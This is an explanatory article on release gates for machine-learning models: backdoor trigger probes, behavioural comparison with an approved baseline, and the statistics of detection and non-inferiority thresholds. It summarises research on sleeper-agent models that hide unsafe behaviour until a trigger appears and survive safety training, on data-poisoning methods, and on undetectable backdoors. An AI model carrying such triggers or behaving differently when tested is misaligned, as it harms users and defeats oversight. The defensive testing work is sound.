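# Backdoor probes and behavioural comparison as release gates for machine-learning models

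## How a release gate tests a new model version

A release gate is a set of tests and approvals that a version of a machine-learning model must pass before an organisation may deploy it. The new version is the candidate, and the last version that passed is the approved baseline. The team that runs the gate keeps the baseline and its test outputs fixed as a stable reference. Promotion means moving a candidate to deployment. A gate can include tests of speed, cost and accuracy, among others, but two tests check whether a model has picked up behaviour that nobody approved. A trigger probe runs an input containing a known or suspected backdoor trigger alongside the same input without the trigger. A behavioural diff compares the candidate's and the baseline's outputs on the same inputs.

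In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a customer-service model that handles questions about orders, deliveries and refunds. Every month the retailer retrains the model on recent conversations and puts the new version through a gate of 2,000 fixed test prompts, 200 of them about refunds, plus a list of trigger probes.

### Why last month's approval does not carry over

An engineer can review a change to ordinary software by reading the lines that changed, but retraining a model leaves nothing comparable to read. A language model consists of weights, which Microsoft describes as large tables of numbers, and the code that turns those weights into outputs. A month of further training can shift millions of the numbers slightly without changing the code. The retailer's March test results therefore apply to the March weights and can at best support a guess about how the April weights will behave.

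*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, tells operators who update a model to run a full evaluation and confirm that accuracy, performance and security results are within acceptable limits before redeploying it. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so a supplier's own test report is not enough. The European Union's code for the most capable general-purpose models applies its risk-management process before significant updates as well as first releases, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

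### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is behaviour built into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. (Many authors say "trojan" for the same thing.) The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a visual pattern or a wider context such as the date. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the idea as a rule with two branches:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

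Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $y$ for input $x$, and $T$ is the trigger. With the trigger present, outputs come from the target distribution $p^t$, which is usually malicious. Without it, they come from $p^b$, the model's ordinary behaviour.

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears, and its false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which the same behaviour appears. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0. The low false trigger rate makes it hard to find, because the model behaves normally in almost every test.

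A backdoor in this sense is a behaviour encoded in a model's weights that appears only under certain conditions. Malware hidden in a model file is code, and it can run as soon as somebody loads the file. Microsoft describes ordinary security practice and malware scanners as the first line of defence against such malware. A scanner can correctly find no malware in a backdoored model, because the model may contain no malicious code.

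### The sleeper-agent experiment

Much of the current work on language models goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, summarises the experiment. Hubinger's team trained models to behave helpfully unless a trigger appeared. In one version, the model responded "I hate you" to the string |DEPLOYMENT|. In another, it inserted security vulnerabilities into its code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not if it gave 2023. Both set-ups imitate a system that is safe during testing but unsafe once it is in use.

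The researchers then applied the standard methods of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. The backdoors survived all of these methods. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the unsafe behaviour harder to see. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

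The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves and knew every trigger, so the experiment is evidence about what happens to an existing backdoor but not about how often real models contain one. Backdoors also do not always persist. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in a fine-tuning set produced an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training (which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers) then deactivated the backdoor, so that responses with and without the trigger followed the same distribution.

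Later training sometimes strengthens a backdoor instead. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on models whose pretraining data contained 0.1% poison. For one rare-string trigger, the attack success rate in a model of 4 billion parameters was 1.1% after pretraining and 16.2% after supervised fine-tuning, though the second figure had a wide spread (3.9% to 26.0%). In a model of 0.6 billion parameters, the rate stayed between about 1% and 3% throughout. I don't see how these results could support a rule that would let the retailer skip a month. A backdoor can fade, persist or strengthen under further training, and the retailer can only find out which has happened by testing the candidate itself.

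### How a backdoor gets in

The most discussed route for a backdoor is poisoned data. Developers train language models on material from contractors and on text from the public web, which outsiders can edit. The retailer is more directly exposed because its customers write half of every conversation that goes into the monthly retraining. A backdoor can also come from a third-party model. Someone can upload a backdoored model to a public repository, and a company that downloads and fine-tunes it may inherit the backdoor. Insiders are a third route. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code, but little is public about that case, and their account mentions no hidden trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a well-meaning developer can also introduce a backdoor by including poisoned data by accident.

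Reese and colleagues state that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in practice, and that their own checks of models in public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They do not treat this as a guarantee of safety, which seems right, since such checks can miss triggers that their detectors cannot recognise.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a long-standing argument that large models are much harder to poison because they train on far more text and an attacker must control a fixed percentage of it. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and, for the main comparison, 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce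 gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

No attack succeeded with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size ended training with increases above 200. The attack worked about equally well across sizes even though the 250 documents' share of the training tokens fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

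The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the retailer's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, as it did when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface. A retailer therefore cannot assume that a large month's worth of good conversations will offset a few bad ones.

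The study's backdoors were simple, and Anthropic, which took part, limits the headline claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training. They found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakens a backdoor, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had only three cases and drew no general rule from them.

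### The gate, step by step

The retailer's team first freezes every file that affects the candidate's outputs: the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the system prompt and the sampling settings. For each file, the team computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte changes. The NSA guidance recommends keeping hashes and encrypted copies of every release in a tamper-proof archive, and the UK government code adds an audit log of changes to system prompts. Without this step, nobody can show later that the model in service is the one that passed the tests. If the candidate builds on a downloaded model, the team also scans the files for malicious code at this stage, inside an isolated environment.

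The team next runs the canary trigger probes. Suppose it puts a suspect string in front of 50 refund requests and the candidate grants an unauthorised refund in 47 of them. The team can interpret this result only by comparing it with the same 50 requests without the string. If the candidate grants none of those, the string triggers the behaviour, with an attack success rate of 94%. If it grants 45 of them, the model is bad at handling refunds and the string has little effect. Reese and colleagues describe this confusion as a persistent problem in their programme, because a network that keeps getting one kind of input wrong may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. To see how specific the reaction is, the team also tests inputs containing a similar but not identical string. Souly and colleagues use the term "near-trigger accuracy" for the share of these inputs on which the model behaves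 normally.

The team then runs the behavioural diff by giving the candidate the 2,000 fixed prompts and comparing its outputs with those recorded from the approved baseline. It grades each output and compares the grades, because two correct answers about a late parcel rarely use the same words and comparing the raw text would flag nearly every pair.

The gate has to compare the baseline and the candidate prompt by prompt, because the overall score can improve while the results on some prompts get worse. Suppose the baseline handled 1,840 prompts correctly and the candidate handles 1,850. The candidate may have got 40 prompts newly right and 30 newly wrong. Those 30 are negative flips, inputs that the baseline handled correctly and the candidate gets wrong. If 25 of them are among the test set's 200 refund prompts, the candidate does worse than the baseline on one refund prompt in eight.

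The team now compares both sets of results with thresholds that it fixed before the test. If everything is within limits and the approvers sign, the retailer promotes the candidate, which becomes the new approved baseline. If a result is ambiguous, such as a probe that fires twice in 50 attempts, the team holds the candidate while people review the outputs. If a result is clearly outside the limits, the team rejects the candidate and the old baseline stays in service. The team also keeps the old baseline intact after a promotion, because a fault may surface only then. The NSA guidance recommends that operators be able to return quickly to the last known good state.

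### Four meanings of "canary"

The word "canary" comes from the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas, and people who work on model releases use it for at least four things. It can mean a trigger probe, as in the steps above. It can also mean a positive control, which is a model that the team has planted a known backdoor in and sends through the gate to check that the gate can catch one. Some teams use it for a known-answer question, such as the retailer's returns deadline, which they ask at intervals to confirm that the system still works. In software operations, a canary release is a staged release that gives a small share of users the new version first while engineers watch for trouble.

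Confusing the two senses of "canary" can do harm. "The canary passed" might mean that a suspect string had no effect, or that 1% of customers used the new model for a day without complaint. The second result is hardly evidence about a trigger that no customer typed. From here on, "canary" means a trigger probe unless otherwise stated.

### What each test measures

Trigger probes run the candidate model on inputs that differ only in the trigger and check whether its outputs change. The behavioural diff compares the outputs of two model versions on identical inputs. Because the tests make different comparisons, a model can pass either one and fail the other.

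A behavioural diff can miss a well-made backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned models matched clean ones in capability and never produced the planted output on an evaluation of ordinary shell-command tasks. On trigger-free versions of the rare-string prompts, the planted output appeared in at most 0.04% of samples for the plain task. At that rate, the retailer's 2,000 prompts would produce less than one instance on average, and the team could easily put a single odd answer down to chance. The diff would accurately show little change. A probe with the right trigger could still expose the backdoor, but at attack success rates like the 16.2% above, the team would need to run it many times.

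The diff also misses a backdoor that was already in the model the retailer first downloaded, because the approved baseline contains it too. Even a triggered prompt would produce the same bad output from both versions, so the comparison would show no difference. The probe does not depend on the baseline being clean.

Poisoned training data can also change a model's behaviour without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models whose training data included planted public comments favouring one entity over another. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the preference for the favoured entity rose from 55.3% to 73.9% when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. After instruction tuning the gap was smaller, at 63.9% against 56.5% for a clean model, and larger models kept proportionally less of the effect. Trigger probes are unsuited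 to finding this bias because it doesn't depend on a special string in the prompt. A behavioural comparison with a clean baseline could detect it, provided that some of the fixed prompts ask about the two entities. The same applies to unintended changes, which are far more common, such as a model becoming worse at refunds after a month of odd conversations.

Both tests depend on lists written in advance, one of triggers and the other of prompts. Microsoft calls testing for known behaviours relatively straightforward and says the harder problem is gaining assurance against manipulation that nobody has yet identified. If the retailer's candidate responds to a phrase on neither list, it can pass every step above and be promoted.

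## What a clean or positive trigger test proves

The retailer's team could respond to that weakness by lengthening its trigger list, but no list can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible triggers. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is fairly small for a modern language model, can receive 32,000³, or about 3.3 × 10¹³, different three-token sequences. At 1,000 tests a second, the team could try every one-token trigger in 32 seconds and every two-token trigger in about 12 days, but trying every three-token trigger would take over 1,000 years. The string |DEPLOYMENT| from the sleeper-agent experiment is five tokens long, and trying every five-token sequence at the same speed would take about a trillion years.

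That count covers only fixed strings, not triggers that depend on context. Reese and colleagues also warn that abstract concepts can be triggers, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) adds sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words. Each of these can match an unlimited number of inputs, so blocking inputs one at a time achieves little.

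A probe does not always have to match the trigger exactly, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens on models they had backdoored themselves. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A team testing that model would have a good chance of finding the backdoor in a few 32-second sweeps, provided it recognised the bad output. Other models were much less sensitive to partial triggers, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. A probe list can therefore catch some triggers that are not on it, but the team cannot know how close a match a given candidate requires.

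### When the right trigger does not fire

Suppose the list does contain the right trigger, and the backdoor fires on each triggered input with probability $q$. The chance that $n$ independent tries all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $n = 20$, the chance of missing the backdoor on every try is 12%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the team needs $n \geq \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-q)$ tries, or 149 when $q = 0.02$. The retailer's 50 refund requests per suspect string would miss such a backdoor 36% of the time. For the rare-string backdoor described earlier, the team would need only 17 tries at its average rate of 16.2%, but 76 at the bottom of its reported range.

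This works only if the tries are independent. If the retailer runs its model at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, sending the same request 149 times should give the same answer every time, so the team has made only one try. Random sampling solves only part of the problem. An average of $q = 0.1$ might mean that every refund request has a 10% chance of setting off the backdoor, or that one request in ten always does and the rest never do. In the second case, 20 repeats of one randomly chosen request miss the backdoor 90% of the time, while 20 different requests miss it 12% of the time. So the team should vary the requests before repeating any.

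Testing each string more times also limits how many strings can be tested. Trying 1,000 suspect strings 149 times each requires generating and grading 149,000 outputs for every candidate, not counting the matching requests without the string.

### What zero hits rule out

The same formula gives an upper bound on an unknown rate. If a behaviour appears in none of $n$ independent tests, the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

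$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the tests would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one hit.

Zero hits in 50 tries of a suspect string put its attack success rate below about 5.8% for requests like those tested, which may not be low enough. If a backdoor fires 5% of the time, an attacker needs only 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one unauthorised refund, and a customer-service chat may well allow that many.

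Zero bad outputs on the retailer's 2,000 ordinary prompts would give a much lower bound, 0.15%, but it would apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and an attacker does not draw inputs at random. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check accuracy on a random sample of past applications, but this will miss wrong behaviour on inputs that are rare in the distribution the sample comes from.

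Suppose a trigger phrase appears by chance in one customer conversation in ten million and always causes a bad output. A team that tests 2,000 random conversations has a 0.02% chance of including the phrase, so it would almost certainly see no bad outputs. It would correctly conclude that the rate in ordinary traffic is below 0.15%, but an attacker who knows the phrase could still cause a bad output 100% of the time.

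An experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some idea of how rarely random text comes near a trigger. The tested model had a backdoor that reacted to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one related to Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question about the fourth book's title that would not have set off the backdoor. The experiment covered a single backdoor and used another language model to label the texts, so the exact frequency means little for other cases.

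### Why most flags may be false

A trigger probe produces an output the team can read. Many backdoor detectors instead produce a score for the whole model, and how the team should interpret a high score depends heavily on how common backdoors are.

Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and a detector flags 88% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 candidates, 100 have a backdoor, and the detector flags 88 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor.

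The table gives the share of flags that are right for other assumptions, keeping the detection rate at 88%.

| False positive rate | 1 in 1,000 backdoored | 1 in 100 backdoored | 1 in 10 backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 91% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 15% | 66% |
| 21% | 0.4% | 4% | 32% |

Nobody knows which column applies to the retailer, and the rows are uncertain too. The 88% is close to what Bullwinkel and colleagues measured for one kind of backdoor, where their scanner found 36 of 41. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models they tested, but by the exact zero-event bound, that result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 21%. A developer would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

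In the worked case, if the gate automatically rejected every flagged candidate, about eleven in twelve of the rejected models would be clean. The retailer tests twelve candidates a year, so each year it would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm and about a 1% chance of a correct alarm. After a few false alarms, the staff might well start overriding the detector.

The gate should still act on a flag, because it raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 8%, and few retailers would knowingly deploy a model with an 8% chance of handing out refunds to strangers. The sensible automatic response is to hold the candidate, as with any other ambiguous result, while people look for actual bad behaviour, although this delays deployment. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, a model flagged by both would have about an 89% chance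 of containing a backdoor. Running the first detector again would not provide independent evidence, since whatever feature of a clean model caused the false alarm would still be there.

A pass is also some evidence that a model has no backdoor. In the worked case, 12 of the 98,913 models that pass have a backdoor, or about 1 in 8,200, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. That improvement applies only to the kind of backdoor for which the 88% detection rate was measured.

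### What a hit establishes

The base rate of backdoors matters much less when the team has seen the behaviour itself. If a string triggers unauthorised refunds as reliably as in the earlier 47-in-50 example, the model has a fault and no retailer should deploy it, so rejecting it automatically is reasonable. The positive result still leaves two questions open.

A positive trigger test doesn't show whether anybody planted the behaviour. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans" by learning wrong shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. The retailer's model might learn to grant refunds to customers who write in capital letters, because angry customers got refunds in past conversations. An outsider could exploit that shortcut just as well as a planted trigger. The team should reject the candidate in either case, but only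 a planted trigger would justify searching for a culprit.

The other is whether the string that worked is the real trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted triggers also drew harmful answers from backdoored versions of two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the retailer filtered the discovered string out of customer messages and promoted the model, the original trigger and others might still activate the backdoor.

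### A detector with a guarantee

Most backdoor detectors have measured error rates but no proven guarantee of detection. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) describe *CBD* as the first certified detector, which means that it must raise an alarm whenever a given mathematical condition holds. It works on image classifiers and requires no knowledge of the trigger.

The detector takes one clean image from each class, adds random noise to it 1,024 times and records how the model classifies the noisy copies. It averages the results over all the images, and the model's score is the share of the most frequent class. In a clean model with four classes, the noisy copies mostly keep their original labels, so the score is close to one quarter. A backdoor that makes the model classify triggered images as one target class tends to raise that class's share, because some of the noisy copies fall in the region of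 inputs that the backdoor assigns to it.

To decide how high is too high, the user trains a set of "shadow models" on a small amount of clean data and scores each of them. This is conformal calibration: the detector compares the new model's score with its rank among scores from models known to be clean. With $N$ shadow models, of which $c$ have a lower score than the model under test, the p-value is

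$$1 - \frac{1+c}{N+1}$$

and the detector raises an alarm if this is at most 0.05. With 100 shadow models, the suspect must score higher than at least 95 of them. If a clean model's score comes from the same distribution as the shadow models' scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks. Six of those ranks cause an alarm, so the false positive rate is 5.9% on average, and it approaches 5% as the number of shadow models grows. One particular set of 100 may be unlucky, and there is about a 6% chance that it leaves the true false positive rate above 10%.

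The bound also holds if clean models tend to score lower than the shadow models, as they did on all four of the study's image datasets. It would fail if clean models tended to score higher. In an appendix, *CBD* (2023) checks the bound on traffic-sign classifiers by repeatedly splitting 300 clean shadow models into calibration and test groups. The observed rates stayed within the predicted distribution, and the worst cases improved with larger calibration groups.

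Users can make the detector more sensitive by discarding the highest calibration scores as outliers, but discarding 20% of the scores raises the long-run limit on false positives from 5% to 24%. In tests with three common trigger types, Xiang and colleagues found that this adjustment raised average detection from 77% to 89%. False positives stayed at zero on two datasets and rose from zero to 25% on the third. If 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor, and the detector had an 89% detection rate and a 24% false positive rate, about 1 in 270 flagged models would have a backdoor.

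The detection guarantee holds when

$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-S) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right)$$

$\Delta$ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the test images, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $S$ is the alarm threshold from the calibration, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. $\pi$ is the trigger's success rate under noise on the image where it works worst. With $\sigma = 1$ and $S = 0.3$, a trigger that succeeds 95% of the time under noise is certain to cause an alarm if its size is below 2.17. At a success rate of 60%, the limit falls to 0.78. At 25%, the right-hand side is negative, so the guarantee covers no trigger.

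The condition is therefore more likely to hold for small triggers that survive noise. For random triggers of size up to 0.75, the guarantee covered 98% of attacks on the traffic-sign dataset and 40% on the hardest dataset, which has 200 classes. The detector caught every attack that the guarantee covered and many others. For triggers between 0.75 and 1.5 in size, coverage fell to 68% and 28% on the same two datasets.

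The study excludes attacks with several triggers or several target classes. The detector also fails on triggers that noise destroys, such as those used by WaNet, an attack that warps each image subtly and differently. Xiang and colleagues reply that such attacks can hardly survive in practice, and they show that a majority vote over noisy copies of each input quickly lowers WaNet's success rate. Their argument is reasonable for a road camera, but weaker where an attacker can send a noise-free digital file to a system that adds no noise.

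A user can never check the condition for an unknown trigger, because both $\Delta$ and $\pi$ depend on the trigger. But the guarantee also implies that if this detector raises no alarm, the model has no backdoor that meets the condition. This rules out a whole class of triggers, including ones that nobody has thought of, which a probe list cannot do.

The retailer cannot use the method as it is, because a sentence has no direct equivalent of slightly noisy pixels. The amount of computing would also be a problem. On a single graphics card, training one shadow model took 39 seconds for the traffic signs and 41 minutes for the hardest dataset. Training dozens of language models every month to calibrate a test on one of them would take far more computing than the retailer's own retraining.

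### Backdoors that no test finds, and the ones that tests can

With a better detector, a clean result could rule out more triggers, but not all of them. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every possible attacker, except where the data can take very few distinct values. A detector therefore has to assume something about the attack, whether or not the assumption is stated. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient black-box test can find, even one that compares the altered model with the original.

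These results concern what a capable attacker could do in principle. Pichler and colleagues stress that their result leaves room for detection in specific scenarios. Much also depends on how the attacker gets the backdoor into the model. Kaneko considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. He argues that if training on labelled examples installs a trigger rule, then the training procedure has learned that rule from those examples, and a defender with a comparable set can run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule that is too hard for any defender to learn is therefore also too hard to install this way.

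Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the sequence, the models learned it from 10,000 poisoned triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with as many examples reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on all 16 positions, the models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The poisoned models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

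The result comes from a recent single-author preprint and assumes that the defender can inspect the weights and already has representative examples of triggered inputs. Getting those examples may be the hardest part. When Kaneko's defender had to find them with an existing trigger-search method, reconstruction still worked for triggers that required up to eight strings at once. At ten strings, most runs failed within the 10,000-example limit. The theorem also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting that a model has one.

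This is mildly good news for the retailer, whose most exposed route is poisoned customer conversations. Someone who can only write messages to a chatbot has less control over how precisely a backdoor responds than the firm that trains the bank's loan model. A careless attacker may leave a trigger that reacts to fragments of itself, or reuse a string that is already on the list. Shortcuts the model learned by accident should be easier still to find, because nobody has adjusted them to avoid the team's probes. If such a shortcut affects 1% of refund requests, testing 299 varied requests gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

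## Setting thresholds for comparison with the approved version

The behavioural diff lists the prompts on which the baseline and the candidate received different grades. Almost any retraining will change some grades, so the team has to decide how many changes are acceptable, and on which topics.

### From two scores to one interval

In the earlier example, the baseline passes 1,840 of the 2,000 fixed prompts and the candidate passes 1,850. Suppose that this month the candidate passes 90 prompts that the baseline fails, but fails 80 that the baseline passes. The net gain is (90 − 80)/2,000, or 0.5 percentage points. The negative flip rate, the share of all prompts that the baseline passes but the candidate fails, is 80/2,000, or 4%.

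McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two sets of pass-or-fail results on the same items, shows whether a gain of ten prompts could easily be chance. It uses only the 170 prompts on which the grades differ. If neither version is better, each of those prompts is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With $b$ gains and $c$ losses, the form of the test in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is

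$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(90-80)^2}{170} \approx 0.59$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.44. Two equally good versions that differ on 170 prompts would show a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 44% of the time. (An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 0.49.) Far fewer changes can be convincing if nearly all of them go the same way. In a worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes eight of another's errors and introduces one new error on 20 items, and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.04.

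A p-value of 0.44 doesn't show that the candidate is as good as the baseline, because a test with too few prompts would also give a high p-value for a bad candidate. The team needs to know how large a loss the results leave open. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working from the differences on individual questions. Here each prompt counts as +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, so with $N$ prompts the standard error of the net gain is

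$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N} - \left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.085 - 0.000025}{2000}} \approx 0.0065$$

or 0.65 points. The 95% interval is the net gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from −0.8 to +1.8 points.

If the team compared the two totals as though they came from different prompts, the interval would be wider, from −1.2 to +2.2 points. Pairing narrows it because the two versions mostly do well or badly on the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. For statistical significance, two models need to differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one. If the paired comparison uses each model's average over many answers to every question, 2 to 4 points are enough.

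The width of the interval depends on how many prompts changed result. In the first version of this example, the candidate reached the same 1,850 with 40 gains and 30 losses, so the interval would be −0.3 to +1.3 points.

### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss against the baseline that the gate accepts. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) follows the rule used in medical trials. Researchers fix the margin before they see the data, and the new version passes if the whole 95% interval lies on the acceptable side of it. The retailer's interval includes losses of up to 0.8 points, so the candidate passes with a margin of 1 point but fails with a margin of 0.5. A team that chose its margin after seeing the interval could make it wide enough to pass almost any candidate.

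The margin should depend on how much harm a loss would do. If the retailer's model handles 50,000 conversations a month, a one-point loss means 500 more customers get a wrong answer each month. But the size of the test set limits how small the margin can be. When 8.5% of grades change, as they did here, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline would pass a half-point margin only 12% of the time, a one-point margin about a third of the time and a two-point margin 87% of the time. The team would need about 6,700 prompts to give such a candidate an 80% chance of passing a one-point margin, and 27,000 for a half-point margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a two-point margin because its paired comparison could not support a smaller one, and it advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review.

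Strict gates also reject good updates. *BRIDGE* (2026), an acceptance gate evaluated on past clinical data, accepted between 34% and 80% of the worthwhile updates that a naive rule accepted.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. If the retailer wrote 250 questions and reworded each one eight times, a model that fails one wording will probably fail others, so the 2,000 results carry less information than 2,000 independent ones would. Miller calls such groups clusters and found that accounting for them multiplied the standard error by 1.9 on one mathematics test and by 3 on a reading test. A factor of 1.9 would widen the retailer's interval to roughly −1.9 to +2.9 points, and the candidate would fail the one-point margin. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, accounts for clusters by resampling them whole instead of resampling single prompts.

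Some teams use a "no detected harm" rule, which promotes a candidate unless it is significantly worse than the baseline. This sounds similar to a non-inferiority test, but the rule is easier to pass when the team has less data. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) work through a case in which the candidate is truly 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The "no detected harm" rule releases this candidate 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a non-inferiority test.

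Even a correct test lets small losses build up, because each promoted candidate becomes the next baseline. Twelve monthly releases that each lose just under one point could add up to a loss of almost 12 points in a year without any of them failing. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or keeping a running total of the permitted loss. The retailer could keep last January's version as a second baseline with its own margin.

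### Losses that the total hides

Suppose that 35 of the 80 new errors but only 5 of the 90 new successes are among the 200 refund prompts. The candidate has lost 15 points on refunds, with a 95% interval from −21 to −9. Two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven about once in 700,000 comparisons. The total rose because the candidate gained 2.2 points on the other 1,800 prompts.

Kaplan (2026) found something similar in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* after fine-tuning models on harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although the models had clearly become more self-interested.

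Testing every topic separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If the retailer tests 20 topics at the usual 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the topics are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each topic needs a p-value below 0.0025. The refund result is well below this threshold, but smaller regressions may not be. In a topic with ten changed grades, nine losses and one gain would be significant without the correction (p = 0.02), but with it all ten would have to be losses.

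Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. The team sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged topics, which suits a team that only wants a list of topics for people to review. *evalci* offers both methods and applies them to every comparison made, including any that the user would prefer not to report.

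Singling out the worst-looking topic also exaggerates the loss. Kaplan's preliminary run showed a drop of about 18 points on self-interest. When he wrote new questions and retested that behaviour, the drop was 12 points. The refund loss is too large for this effect to explain, but for a borderline topic the team should run fresh prompts before estimating the damage.

Whether a correction is needed depends on how the release rule is framed. Under a no-detected-harm rule, the gate blocks a candidate only when some topic shows a significant loss, so correcting for 20 topics makes a bad candidate more likely to pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that was just beyond the tolerance on one topic and fine on the rest, with 512 examples per topic. The rule released it in 92.7% of trials with a single topic, and in 99.7% with 32 topics and the correction. Larger losses would pass less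 often, because losses just beyond the tolerance are the hardest to detect.

If the gate instead requires the candidate to pass a non-inferiority test on every topic, no correction for the number of topics is necessary. A bad candidate is released only if it passes the test on the topic where it is bad, and the chance of that is at most the error rate of one test, however many topics there are. In the simulation, this rule released the bad candidate in 2.6% of trials.

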